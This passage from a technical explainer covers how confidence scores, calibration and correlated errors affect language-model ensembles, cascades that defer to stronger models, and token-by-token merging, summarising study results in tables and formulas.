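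B's answer is the better choice at every possible $q$, so the calibrated scores pick the right winner, but they only narrow the probability that it is correct to between 0.57 and 1. Choosing B's answer also assumes that A's accuracy when it gives a score of 0.79 doesn't depend on B's score. If B tends to give 0.84 on medical questions and A is better at medicine, A's answer may be the better choice, and finding this out would require labelled questions on which the two models disagree.

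With three members, shared errors can change which answer wins. Suppose one member gives X a probability of 0.90 and the other two each give Y 0.80. These scores produce odds of 16 to 9 for Y if all three members are independent, but 9 to 4 for X if the two that favor Y are copies of each other and so count only once. Akasukpe and colleagues cite a proof by Balasubramanian and colleagues that correlated errors can change which label is most probable in this way.

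### A test in which calibration changed nothing

*How (not) to ensemble LVLMs for VQA* (Alazraki, Castrejon and colleagues, 2023) compared raw and corrected scores from PaLI, PaLM and GPT-3, which are now old models. The 1,000 questions were about details of things in pictures, such as plants, animals and landmarks, and each model used Wikipedia text that Google Lens had found for the picture. The score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

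| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PaLM alone, the best single model | 49.4% |
| Answer with the highest score | 49.2% |
| Weighted vote | 49.2% |
| Logistic regression on the three scores | 50.6% |
| Perfect choice among the three answers | 57.5% |

This weighted vote averaged the scores of models that gave the same answer instead of adding them, so an answer's score did not rise just because more models gave it. That is probably why the vote did no better than choosing the answer with the highest individual score.

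The scores had some value, since a random choice among the three answers would have been right only about 44% of the time. But always using PaLM's answer, which requires no scores, was slightly more accurate than either rule.

Alazraki and colleagues then fitted a temperature to each model. ECE fell for all three, and choosing the highest corrected score was exactly as accurate as choosing the highest raw one. The last column of this table is the Brier score that each model would get if every answer had a score equal to the model's accuracy:

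| Model | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Corrected ECE | Corrected Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLI | 34.6% | 0.121 | 0.039 | 0.164 | 0.226 |
| PaLM | 49.4% | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.256 | 0.250 |
| GPT-3 | 47.1% | 0.272 | 0.127 | 0.221 | 0.249 |

PaLM's corrected scores were slightly worse than giving every answer the same score. Accurate scores mattered most for PaLM, because the ensemble method had to determine when to abandon its answers.

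PaLM was wrong and another model right on 8.1% of the questions. To gain from these, the ensemble has to switch away from PaLM on them without switching on questions that PaLM got right. Rescaling PaLM's scores changes how often the ensemble switches, but it doesn't make the scores better at ranking PaLM's right answers above its wrong ones. If the scores barely separate the two, the extra switches lose about as many correct answers as they gain.

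The result is still limited evidence against calibration. PaLM and GPT-3 remained badly calibrated after the correction, with ECEs of about 0.13. The formula raised each score to a power, so a score of 1 stayed at 1 however often such answers were wrong. A correction that also shifts scores, such as Platt scaling, might have changed more choices. The logistic regression, which could give each model its own shift and slope, gained 1.2 points, or only 12 questions.

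Length normalisation had the opposite effect to temperature scaling. Replacing the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean made raw ECE worse for every model, for example from 0.107 to 0.175 for PaLM, but made all three ways of combining the models more accurate, by 0.5 to 0.7 points. The gains are small enough to be luck, but normalisation could plausibly have caused them by changing the order of competing answers, which matters for selection even if the scores fit accuracy less well. Suppose one model's answer has three tokens at 0.90 each and another's has a single token at 0.80. The second answer scores higher under the product (0.80 to 0.73), but the first scores higher under the geometric mean (0.90 to 0.80).

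AUROC can miss this too, because it mostly compares answers to different questions. A score that depends only on how hard a question is could have a high AUROC, since easy questions get more right answers, but it couldn't help choose between two answers to the same question. A builder should therefore test the scores on questions where one member is right and another wrong, and count how often the right answer has the higher score.

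The same problem can arise when a single model answers repeatedly. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared votes weighted by stated confidence with plain majority votes, for models trained in three ways. Weighting raised average accuracy by 1.5 points with the paper's own training method and by 0.4 with GRPO, but lowered it by 0.8 with RLCR, a method that rewards calibration. The RLCR model stated only a few distinct confidence values, so the weights did little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

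### The case for raw scores

Smith and Ferrie argue that an ensemble can work without explicit calibration. They tested their 34 scores for image-reading models on 24 ensembles and 20 datasets, with two versions of the prompt. Twenty of the ensembles mixed models, and the other four each used three answers from one model. Each member scored only its own answer, and the ensemble chose the answer with the best score.

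With a suitable score, most ensembles beat their best member, including many that mixed different architectures. Simple scores also held up against combiners that need training. On A-OKVQA, a set of common-sense questions about pictures, the length-normalised score improved on the best member by 2.6%, while a published method with a trained combiner had reported 2.2% for a similar ensemble. (The comparison is approximate, because Smith and Ferrie could not rebuild the same ensemble.)

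They also have practical reasons for avoiding calibration. Calibration needs labelled questions, and many image datasets come without a training set. The builder has to choose a method and a calibration set, and the result may not suit the next task. A model that handles many tasks loses some of the advantage of its generality if its ensemble has to be fitted for each one.

Alazraki and colleagues concluded that token probabilities were too unreliable for ensembles and that asking models about their own answers might be no better. In their tests, PaLI reported confidence in 17% to 65% of answers, depending on how the question was worded. Smith and Ferrie attribute earlier failures to narrow tests. They reply that results vary greatly with the dataset, the ensemble members and the prompt, and that versions of P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, were among the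 best-performing scores in their tests.

The table shows how many points each of four ensembles scored above or below its best member on each dataset. The ensembles use the version of P(True) that Smith and Ferrie consider the best score overall. MMMU covers many academic fields, MathVista tests mathematics with pictures, and OCRBench tests reading text in images. MMSafetyBench measures how often attempts to get unsafe replies fail, and WildVision measures how often a reply beats a reference answer.

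| Ensemble | MMMU | MathVista | OCRBench | MMSafetyBench | WildVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL, MiniCPM, Ministral and InternVL | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.0 | −4.0 | −3.5 |
| GLM 4.6V and Qwen 3.5 | −5.6 | −5.7 | +1.0 | −10.3 | −11.2 |
| GLM 4.6V and Qwen 3.5 with reasoning | +3.0 | +2.1 | +0.9 | −3.7 | −2.4 |
| Three answers from Qwen 3.5 with reasoning | +1.6 | +2.4 | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.7 |

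The only ensemble that improved on all five datasets took its three answers from a single model, so their scores were already on one scale.

### What the raw scores need in order to work

Smith and Ferrie got their strongest results by picking the best of the 34 scores for each ensemble, dataset and prompt after seeing the outcomes, which makes the method look better than it is. If all 34 scores were equally good and each result had an independent random error of one point, the best result would look about two points better than it should. The real bias is probably smaller, because many of the scores are variants of one another. With one score fixed in advance, many combinations of ensemble and dataset fell short of the best member by more than 10%. No score came within half a percent of the best in more than about 30% of the experiments.

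The pair of GLM and Qwen 3.5 reached 66.7% on MMMU, although Qwen alone reached 72.3%. Smith and Ferrie trace such losses to GLM's overconfidence, and they print the P(True) scores for a few questions from another dataset. On three of these, GLM was wrong and Qwen 3.5 was right:

| Question | GLM's score for its wrong answer | Qwen's score for its right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
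| 114 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 204 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

In all three cases, the wrong answer has the highest score. Lowering GLM's scores would probably fix the first case. The other two are harder, because Qwen scored the right answers lower than two wrong answers in the same sample, which it gave 0.27 and 0.28. Calibration can correct the mismatch in scale between the two models, but not their poor discrimination between right and wrong answers.

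Another version of P(True), which uses the probability of "True" at the first token of the model's verdict, did better for a reason unrelated to confidence. GLM nearly always opens its verdict with a formatting marker, so its score is close to zero whether it judges the answer true or false. The ensemble therefore almost always takes Qwen's answer, which brought it to 72.5% on MMMU. This version ranked first across all the experiments, but Smith and Ferrie call its lead spurious. When they paired GLM with the reasoning version of Qwen, the same score gave only 62.4%, about what GLM achieves alone. The reasoning model probably also opens with something other than "True", so the ensemble discarded the better model's answers.

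Prompts that ask for short answers improved the ensembles' gains over their best members but could lower the ensembles' accuracy. In one mixed ensemble of three models, the best member averaged 75.6% with the usual prompts and 65.7% with the short-answer prompts. With one of the token scores, the ensemble averaged 74.5% and 66.3%. The short-answer prompts moved it from 1.1 points below its best member to 0.6 points above, but lowered its accuracy by about eight points.

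Smith and Ferrie leave corrected scores to future work. Their results show that raw scores can be enough when the builder knows which score suits the members and the task. Finding that out takes labelled questions, which could also be used to fit a correction. Using raw scores therefore reduces the need for labelled questions only if a choice made on one task carries over to the next, and their results suggest that it often doesn't.

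They therefore recommend starting with several answers from one strong model, since the worst case is still a good single model. They recommend a mixed ensemble only when the conditions of use are narrow and well understood.

### Learning which answer to trust

A trained combiner can use signals that no single score contains. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, built one for three open models of seven to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model wrote out its reasoning and a final answer. The combiner's inputs included:

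- how similar each answer's text was to the others, and whether it belonged to the largest group
- the length and wording of the answer
- marks for the quality of the reasoning, from one of the three models
- the model's stated confidence and the average log-probability of its final answer's tokens
- which model wrote the answer, and how accurate that model had been on the same dataset.

Kallem used 800 questions from each of four datasets for training and validation, and 200 from each for the test.

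| Method | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.8% | 38.7% | 70.1% | 42.3% |
| Best single model for each dataset | 62.5% | 41.8% | 73.2% | 45.1% |
| Logistic regression | 65.8% | 44.0% | 74.4% | 47.6% |
| Network over the graph of similar answers | 68.2% | 46.7% | 76.0% | 50.1% |

The best combiner gained 4.6 points on average over the best single model. Even logistic regression gained 2.3 points, about twice what Alazraki and colleagues got from the three scores alone.

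Kallem removed groups of inputs from a combiner made of decision trees, which had an average accuracy of 59.1% with all inputs. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points, to below that of the best single model, without the similarity and grouping of answers. It fell by 3.8 points without the confidence scores and the information about each model. The second group included stated confidence, the model's identity and its past accuracy as well as token probabilities, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the token probabilities contributed. The accounting study in the previous section also found that a trained combiner gained most from information other than the models' probabilities.

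The study is small, and Kallem describes a question on which most models repeated a myth about vaccines while two others gave a careful answer, which is impossible with three models. This kind of combiner also needs retraining when a member model changes, and it may fail on tasks where the pattern of agreement is different.

Simpler weights can also help. Rozza and colleagues combined nine models of up to three billion parameters on 1,560 questions. They estimated each model's reliability from agreement alone and used it in the log-odds formula. Using the spread of each model's repeated answers, instead of only its top answer, raised accuracy 8.4 points above a majority vote. The reliability weights added another 5.5 points, for an accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 75.0% for the best single model. Weights estimated from labelled questions were not significantly better.

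Such gains are not guaranteed with stronger members. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested a type of weighting that Cooke developed for human experts, based on how well each member's probabilities did on questions with known answers. With three leading models on MMLU-Pro, these weights gave the most accurate ensemble and the lowest Brier score, but the strongest single model was slightly more accurate.

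### How often models share errors

Voting and log-odds weighting help most when the models in an ensemble make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

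| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An ensemble of the strongest models from several companies may therefore be less varied than it appears.

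The models' errors overlapped even more on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

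One way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. If $k$ members' errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, a standard formula gives

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise that number above 2.6. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when every pair of models is equally correlated, the error rate can level off above zero no matter how many models are added.

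When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Multiplying the odds of nine calibrated members would therefore greatly overstate the probability that a unanimous answer is correct.

Weighting votes by each model's measured accuracy hardly helped. On the main dataset, the weighted vote was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote and 71.8% for the best single model. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best model was right 84.2% of the time and the majority vote 77.7%. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Dropping Gemini, whose errors overlapped heavily with Claude's, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

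These figures probably overstate the problem for factual questions. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many items on which people disagreed, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on a test with fixed answers, where the models chose the better of two replies, the panel was worth only 2.0 votes.

Some other estimates also count agreement on right answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. The calculation compares the spread of their yes votes with what five unrelated voters would produce. Accurate models would agree on most packages even if their mistakes were independent, so this figure isn't a measure of shared errors.

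Voting has a better chance of picking the right answer when questions are open-ended. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that wrong answers to a mathematics problem can be spread over many values, while right answers are all the same. The right answer can then get the most votes even if fewer than half of the members find it. If four of ten members correctly answer 42 and the other six give six different numbers, 42 wins, but it loses if those six share a misreading and all answer 36.

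A builder can measure this on the calibration set by counting how often both members of each pair are wrong and how often they give the same wrong answer. The first count gives $q$ in the formula for two members that disagree.

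## Passing a question to a stronger model when confidence is low

Averaging and voting run every model in the ensemble on every question. A cascade saves some of that computation by calling the large model only when the small model's score is below a threshold. If the small model uses $c_s$ units of computation per question, the large one uses $c_l$, and a share $\rho$ of the questions goes to the large model, the average computation per question is $c_s + \rho c_l$.

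### One threshold for several models

Suppose models A and B are both early stages of a cascade and use the same threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 on raw scores, the cascade accepts A's answers scored at 0.98, of which 79% are right, and rejects B's answers scored at 0.70, of which 84% are right. If the scores are corrected to match those accuracies, a threshold of 0.8 makes the cascade accept B's answers and reject A's.

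Commercial models with similar accuracy can differ widely in the confidence they state in words. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had small models judge whether students' explanations of their mathematics met a marking criterion. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right on 89.5% of 2,100 decisions and GPT-5.4 nano on 88.2%, but their mean stated confidence was about 0.99 and 0.82. A shared threshold of 0.9 would accept nearly all of Gemini's answers and probably reject most of GPT's.

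The mismatch does no harm if each model has its own threshold, tuned on labelled questions. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that a strictly increasing correction does not change which combinations of acceptance rate and error rate are achievable. For example, with A's temperature of 3 and two options, a threshold of 0.90 on the raw scores accepts the same answers as a threshold of 0.68 on the corrected ones.

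Raw token-probability scores can therefore work well in a cascade. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from a pool of eight models and tuned the thresholds on half the questions in each of five benchmarks. With these scores, two-model cascades were on average 2.3 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget.

A correction can still help if it changes the order of one model's answers. Rokon, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRelAnnotator*, describe a cascade of three fine-tuned models at Walmart that grades how relevant an advertised product is to a search, on a five-point scale. All versions in this comparison cost half as much as running the largest model on everything:

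| Correction | ECE | Accuracy of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 88.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.040 | 88.5% |
| Histogram binning | 0.010 | 88.5% |
| Isotonic regression, one map per model | 0.012 | 88.5% |
| Isotonic regression, one map per model and grade | 0.017 | 89.1% |

The corrections that treated all grades alike changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, within the 0.6-point margin of error. Separate maps for each grade did better, although their ECE was not the lowest. The models were overconfident when they gave the top or bottom grade and underconfident when they gave a middle one, so a single threshold treated the grades unequally, much as it does A and B.

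Even with corrected scores, setting a separate threshold for each of the three models saved more than using one threshold for all of them. Thresholds of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 cut the cost by 50%, while a single threshold of 0.85 cut it by 40% at the same accuracy. The best threshold depends on what happens to rejected answers as well as on the score.

### A threshold equal to the large model's accuracy

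A shared scale is more useful when the builder wants to replace models without tuning a new threshold each time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, propose a method for questions with a fixed list of options:

1. Fit a temperature to each model on a calibration set.
2. Measure the large model's accuracy on the same set and use it as the threshold.
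3. Run the small model on each new question, and accept its answer if the corrected score reaches the threshold. Otherwise, run the large model.
4. Decide in advance whether to combine the two models' outputs on the questions passed on. On the calibration set, take the questions where the small model is more confident than the large one. Count those that only the small model gets right and subtract those that only the large model gets right.
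5. If the result is positive, combine the outputs. If not, use the large model's answer alone.

To combine the outputs, the method standardises each model's corrected logits with a mean and spread measured on the calibration set. It then averages the standardised logits, weighted by the two corrected confidence scores for the question.

If the large model is right 80% of the time, the small model's answer stands only when its estimated chance of being right is at least 0.80. This compares the small model's chance on one question with the large model's average over all questions, which can go wrong even when both models are perfectly calibrated. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard:

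| Questions | Small model | Large model | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 95% | Small model's |
| Hard | 55% | 65% | Large model's |

The large model alone would be right 80% of the time, but the cascade is right only 75% because it keeps the small model's answers to the easy questions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the extra loss compared with the best rule based on the small model's score is at most the small model's calibration error plus the average variation in the loss from passing questions on.

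They also prove a lower bound on accuracy among accepted answers. Let $\tau$ be the threshold, $q$ the share of answers accepted, and $\epsilon$ the average gap between a score and the true accuracy at that score, taken over all the model's answers. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} \ge \tau) \ \ge\ \tau - \frac{\epsilon}{q}.$$

Accepted answers have a mean score of at least $\tau$. In the worst case, all of the model's calibration error comes from overconfidence on these answers. Their accuracy is then $\epsilon/q$ below their mean score.

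With a threshold of 0.80, a calibration error $\epsilon$ of 0.02 and 40% of answers accepted, accuracy on the accepted answers is at least $0.80 - 0.02/0.40 = 0.75$. If the model accepts only 10% of its answers, the guarantee falls to 0.60, because the same error could be concentrated in a smaller group. The bound also holds for raw scores, but an $\epsilon$ of 0.20 with 40% accepted would guarantee only 0.30. Actual accuracy is usually higher than the bound, since most accepted answers score above the threshold. But using a measured ECE for $\epsilon$ can make the bound too optimistic, because opposite errors within a bin cancel.

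*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) corrected confidence scores with logistic regressions, fitted to about 300 questions per benchmark and tested on about 1,000. For most models and benchmarks, accuracy among accepted answers was at least as high as the threshold set on the corrected score.

*Conformal Cascade* (2026) starts from an error budget instead. For each question, it forms a set of plausible answers, calibrated to omit the right answer no more often than the budget allows. It accepts a model's answer if that answer is the only one in the set. With one such check and a budget of 5%, it accepts wrong answers on at most 5% of all questions. If it accepts answers to 40% of questions, up to 12.5% of those answers could be wrong.

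### Did calibration produce the gain?

Zhang and colleagues tested their method with Ministral-3-8B as the small model and Gemma-4-26B as the large one on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Cost is the number of parameters run per question, in billions, and the figures are averages over the benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral alone | 66.97% | 8.00 |
| Gemma alone | 69.12% | 26.00 |
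| Cascade using the small model's raw scores | 69.74% | 22.18 |
| Zhang and colleagues' cascade | 70.43% | 21.73 |
| Both models on every question, with fitted weights | 70.84% | 34.00 |

The last row is an asymmetric duo, described earlier for image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues' cascade achieved most of the duo's gain over Gemma at a much lower cost. It avoided about 47% of the calls to Gemma but reduced cost by only 16%, because Ministral still runs on every question.

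No experiment in the paper runs the same method with and without calibration, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from calibration and how much from combining outputs. The cascade in the third row used the gap between Ministral's two highest uncalibrated scores and discarded Ministral's output whenever it called Gemma. It still achieved almost half of the improvement over Gemma alone. The remaining 0.69 points could come from the calibrated scores, the choice of threshold or the combined outputs.

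A separate comparison does isolate the effect of combining outputs, but it uses corrected scores throughout. For six pairs of models on MMLU, the test in step 4 correctly predicted whether combining outputs would beat the large model's answer alone, but it was wrong in some cases on other benchmarks.

In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared corrected and raw scores under the same rule. They grouped questions by the small model's score and measured how much more confident the large model was in each group. The small model answered the questions in the groups where this difference was smallest. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, correction improved accuracy on all five benchmarks, whatever share of questions the small model answered. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, correction made little difference because the small model was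 already well calibrated.

These results don't conflict with Shen's proof, which applies to a threshold on one model's score. The rule Hao and colleagues tested subtracts one model's score from another's, so correcting the scores can change which questions stay with the small model.

### Calibrated scores that make a poor gate

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) studied a cascade that sends out answers automatically when their confidence score is above a threshold and passes the rest to a human reviewer. They tested several confidence scores on 10,705 answers from Gemma 2 2B, 81% of which were right.

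To separate calibration from usefulness, they split the Brier score into the three parts introduced earlier. If $\bar a$ is overall accuracy and each bin $m$ holds a share $w_m$ of the answers, with mean score $c_m$ and accuracy $a_m$, then for narrow bins

$$\text{Brier} \approx \underbrace{\sum_m w_m (c_m-a_m)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_m w_m (a_m-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar a(1-\bar a).$$

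The last column below shows the share of answers that could go out automatically if 95% of them had to be right:

| Score | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained confidence head | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 62.1% |
| Average token log-probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 15.4% |
| Separate judging prompt | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.5% |
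| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.0% |

The confidence head is a small linear classifier that reads the model's internal state after the answer. It had the worst ECE in the table but was by far the most useful for deciding when to pass a question to the stronger model. Stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07 because most of its scores were close to the model's overall accuracy. But it took just eight distinct values, and no threshold on it selected a group of answers with 95% accuracy.

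Platt scaling reduced the head's ECE to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09. The Brier score for stated confidence stayed at 0.15, because stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough, and rescaling could not fix that.

AUROC didn't show the full difference either. It was 0.88 for the head and 0.80 for the average log-probability, yet the head automated four times as many answers. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but a strict gate depends on how many wrong answers rank near the top.

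The head's advantage has only been shown for one small model, and about 98% of the test questions came from SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage. Training the head took tens of thousands of graded answers. On six other question sets, the head automated only 20.7% of answers at the 95% target, even with a threshold chosen on those same answers, compared with 0.3% for the average log-probability.

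Shen found the same limit when moving thresholds between tasks. Shen chose thresholds on ARC so that at most 20% of accepted answers would be wrong, then applied them to TruthfulQA. With raw stated confidence, 32.6% of accepted answers were wrong for Gemma 3 12B and 49.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. After temperature scaling on each task, Gemma's error rate fell to 20.9%, but it accepted far fewer answers. Llama's error rate was still 49.9%, and its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA (AUROC 0.52).

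The success of Burleigh's cascades also depended on how well the first model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence had an AUROC of 0.857, and passing its low-confidence decisions to Claude Opus 4.6 came close to Opus's agreement with human raters at 76% lower cost. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, which had an AUROC of 0.678, and no threshold brought its cascade close to the accuracy of the larger Gemini model.

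### When the stronger model is no better on the doubtful questions

Even a score that reliably identifies the first model's mistakes may send the wrong questions on. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, show that the best rule calls the second model on question $x$ when

$$P(\text{second model right} \mid x) - P(\text{first model right} \mid x) > c,$$

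where $c$ is the cost of the call, expressed as a loss of accuracy. The first model's confidence is enough if it puts questions in the same order as this difference does. It is enough, for instance, when the second model is equally reliable on every question.

Suppose the first model has a 50% chance of answering a law question correctly and a 60% chance on a physics question, while the second model's chances are 50% and 95%. A cascade that can send only one question to the second model should send the physics question, because the second model is no better at the law question. But if it chooses the question on which the first model is less confident, it will send the law question.

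Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which confidence can fail:

- The second model may be a specialist. In one experiment, it had trained on all the dog pictures in ImageNet but few others, and the cascade wasted calls by sending it pictures of other things.
- Some reference answers may be wrong or arbitrary. The first model's confidence is low on such questions, but the second model does no better on them.
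- The questions may change after training, and one model may cope with the change better than the other.

One remedy, tested on image classifiers, is a small network that reads the first model's probabilities and predicts how much the second model would improve on the first. The network helped in all three situations, but added little when both models were generalists trained on clean data. It also overfitted in one test.

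A weaker first model can make a better cascade. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* reports that in its 2025 experiments, Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate alone than Llama 3.3 70B but worked better as a first stage because it was better at checking its own answers.

Bouchard gives a formula for the benefit of using a score instead of passing questions on at random. For two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the average gain over all possible shares passed on is

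$$a_1(1-a_1)\bigl(\text{AUROC}_1 - \tfrac12\bigr) - a_2(1-a_2)\bigl(\text{AUROC}_2 - \tfrac12\bigr).$$

$\text{AUROC}_1$ measures how well the first model's score predicts whether that model is right, and $\text{AUROC}_2$ measures how well the same score predicts whether the second model is right. With accuracies of 60% and 80% and an $\text{AUROC}_1$ of 0.9, the gain is 8.0 points if $\text{AUROC}_2$ is 0.6, but only 3.2 points if $\text{AUROC}_2$ is also 0.9. In the second case, the score mainly reflects difficulty that both models share, so many of the questions passed on are also too hard for the stronger model.

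Bouchard found the same effect with simulated scores in cascades of up to three models. The first score's AUROC for its own model was held at 0.9 while the score was made to depend increasingly on shared difficulty. As that dependence grew, the gain over random choice fell from 4.5 to 1.4 points on MMLU and from 3.9 to −1.1 on a set of mathematics problems. With real scores, allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

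Bouchard also trained scores to predict the second model's advantage, as Jitkrittum and colleagues recommend. In two-model cascades, this gained at most 0.6 points over training on the same token-probability features to predict whether the first model was correct. On three of the five benchmarks, a single raw score based on how concentrated the token probabilities were did better than both trained versions.

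## Merging models token by token

A cascade uses the answer of a single model. An ensemble can also generate one answer from all its members by merging their next-token probabilities at every step. Differences in confidence between the models then matter at every token, and an answer can have hundreds of tokens.

### One step of a merged answer

In GaC, an early method of this kind from Yu, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community*, each new token takes four steps:

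1. Every member reads the prompt and the text written so far, and gives a probability to each token in its own vocabulary.
2. The software maps these probabilities to a common vocabulary.
3. It averages them, usually with equal weights.
4. It picks one token from the average and appends it to the text that every member will read next.

If $p_i(v)$ is member $i$'s probability for token $v$, or zero if its vocabulary lacks that token, the average over $n$ members is

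$$q(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(v).$$

Suppose that models A and B are solving a sum together and have written "The answer is".

| Next token | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.585 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.315 |
| Another number | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ensemble outputs "14" because A's probabilities are more peaked, whether or not A is right more often. The logarithmic average also picks "14". With the temperatures from the earlier examples (3 for A and 0.5 for B), the linear average would be 0.43 for "14" and 0.53 for "15", so the ensemble would output "15".

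The chosen token also affects later ones. Once "14" is in the text, B predicts continuations of "The answer is 14", and its preference for 15 has little further influence. Yu and colleagues present this dependence as an advantage, because correcting one model's wrong token early prevents later errors that build on it. But it can also carry an overconfident model's mistake into the rest of the answer.

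### Calibrated for the next token or for the answer

Mattei and Loureiro distinguish two kinds of calibration in language models. Next-token calibration means that tokens given a probability of 0.7 come next 70% of the time. Semantic calibration, the usual sense of the term, means that an answer's score matches its accuracy.

A token's probability can differ from the model's chance of answering correctly because many tokens are matters of wording. Asked for the capital of Iceland, a model might assign a probability of 0.5 to starting its reply with "It", 0.3 to "The" and 0.2 to "Reykjavík". Those probabilities may match how often such replies start with each word, even if the model almost never gets the capital wrong. Making "It" more probable because the model is usually right would worsen its next-token calibration.

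A temperature fitted to a model's answers can badly distort its predictions when applied to every token. Suppose a model gives one token 0.90 and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over 1,000 tokens. At $T = 3$, the top token's probability falls to 0.02, because the correction raises each of the 1,000 small probabilities and they now add up to 0.98. The model would then have almost no influence on the ensemble's average. The same temperature is harmless on four option letters, where it would lower 0.90 to between 0.50 and 0.68, depending on how the other letters share the rest. An ensemble that corrects its members during generation would therefore probably need to fit the correction at the token level, or apply it only where the text states the answer.

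Correcting token probabilities can still improve confidence scores for whole answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a single fitted temperature consistently improved the calibration and discrimination of answer-level confidence, and did better than more elaborate token-level methods. Changing the token probabilities can improve discrimination, unlike rescaling a finished score, because it changes how often the model produces each answer, and the effect differs from question to question. The result concerns single models, so it doesn't show that separately fitted temperatures would improve a merged text.

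### One word cut in two ways

GaC's common vocabulary is the union of the members' vocabularies, which works well only if the members split words in the same places. Suppose one model splits "Incorrect" into "Inc", "orr" and "ect", while another has a single token for it, and each gives the word a probability of 0.90. The average gives "Inc" and "Incorrect" 0.45 each, so it looks evenly split even though both models strongly favor the same word.

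If the ensemble picks "Inc", the second model has to continue from a fragment that it rarely or never sees at that point. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the ensemble wrote "So" as the start of the name "Sofia". A model that has "Sofia" as one token then produced a stray character, and the merged text kept repeating it.

Yu and colleagues considered such conflicts rare because every pair of models they checked split more than 90% of 5,000 common English words into the same tokens. But when Yun and colleagues repeated the check with InternLM3, Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5, the pairs split only 40% to 60% of the words the same way. For Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, the figure was more than 99%. A builder can run the same check on any set of tokenizers in minutes.

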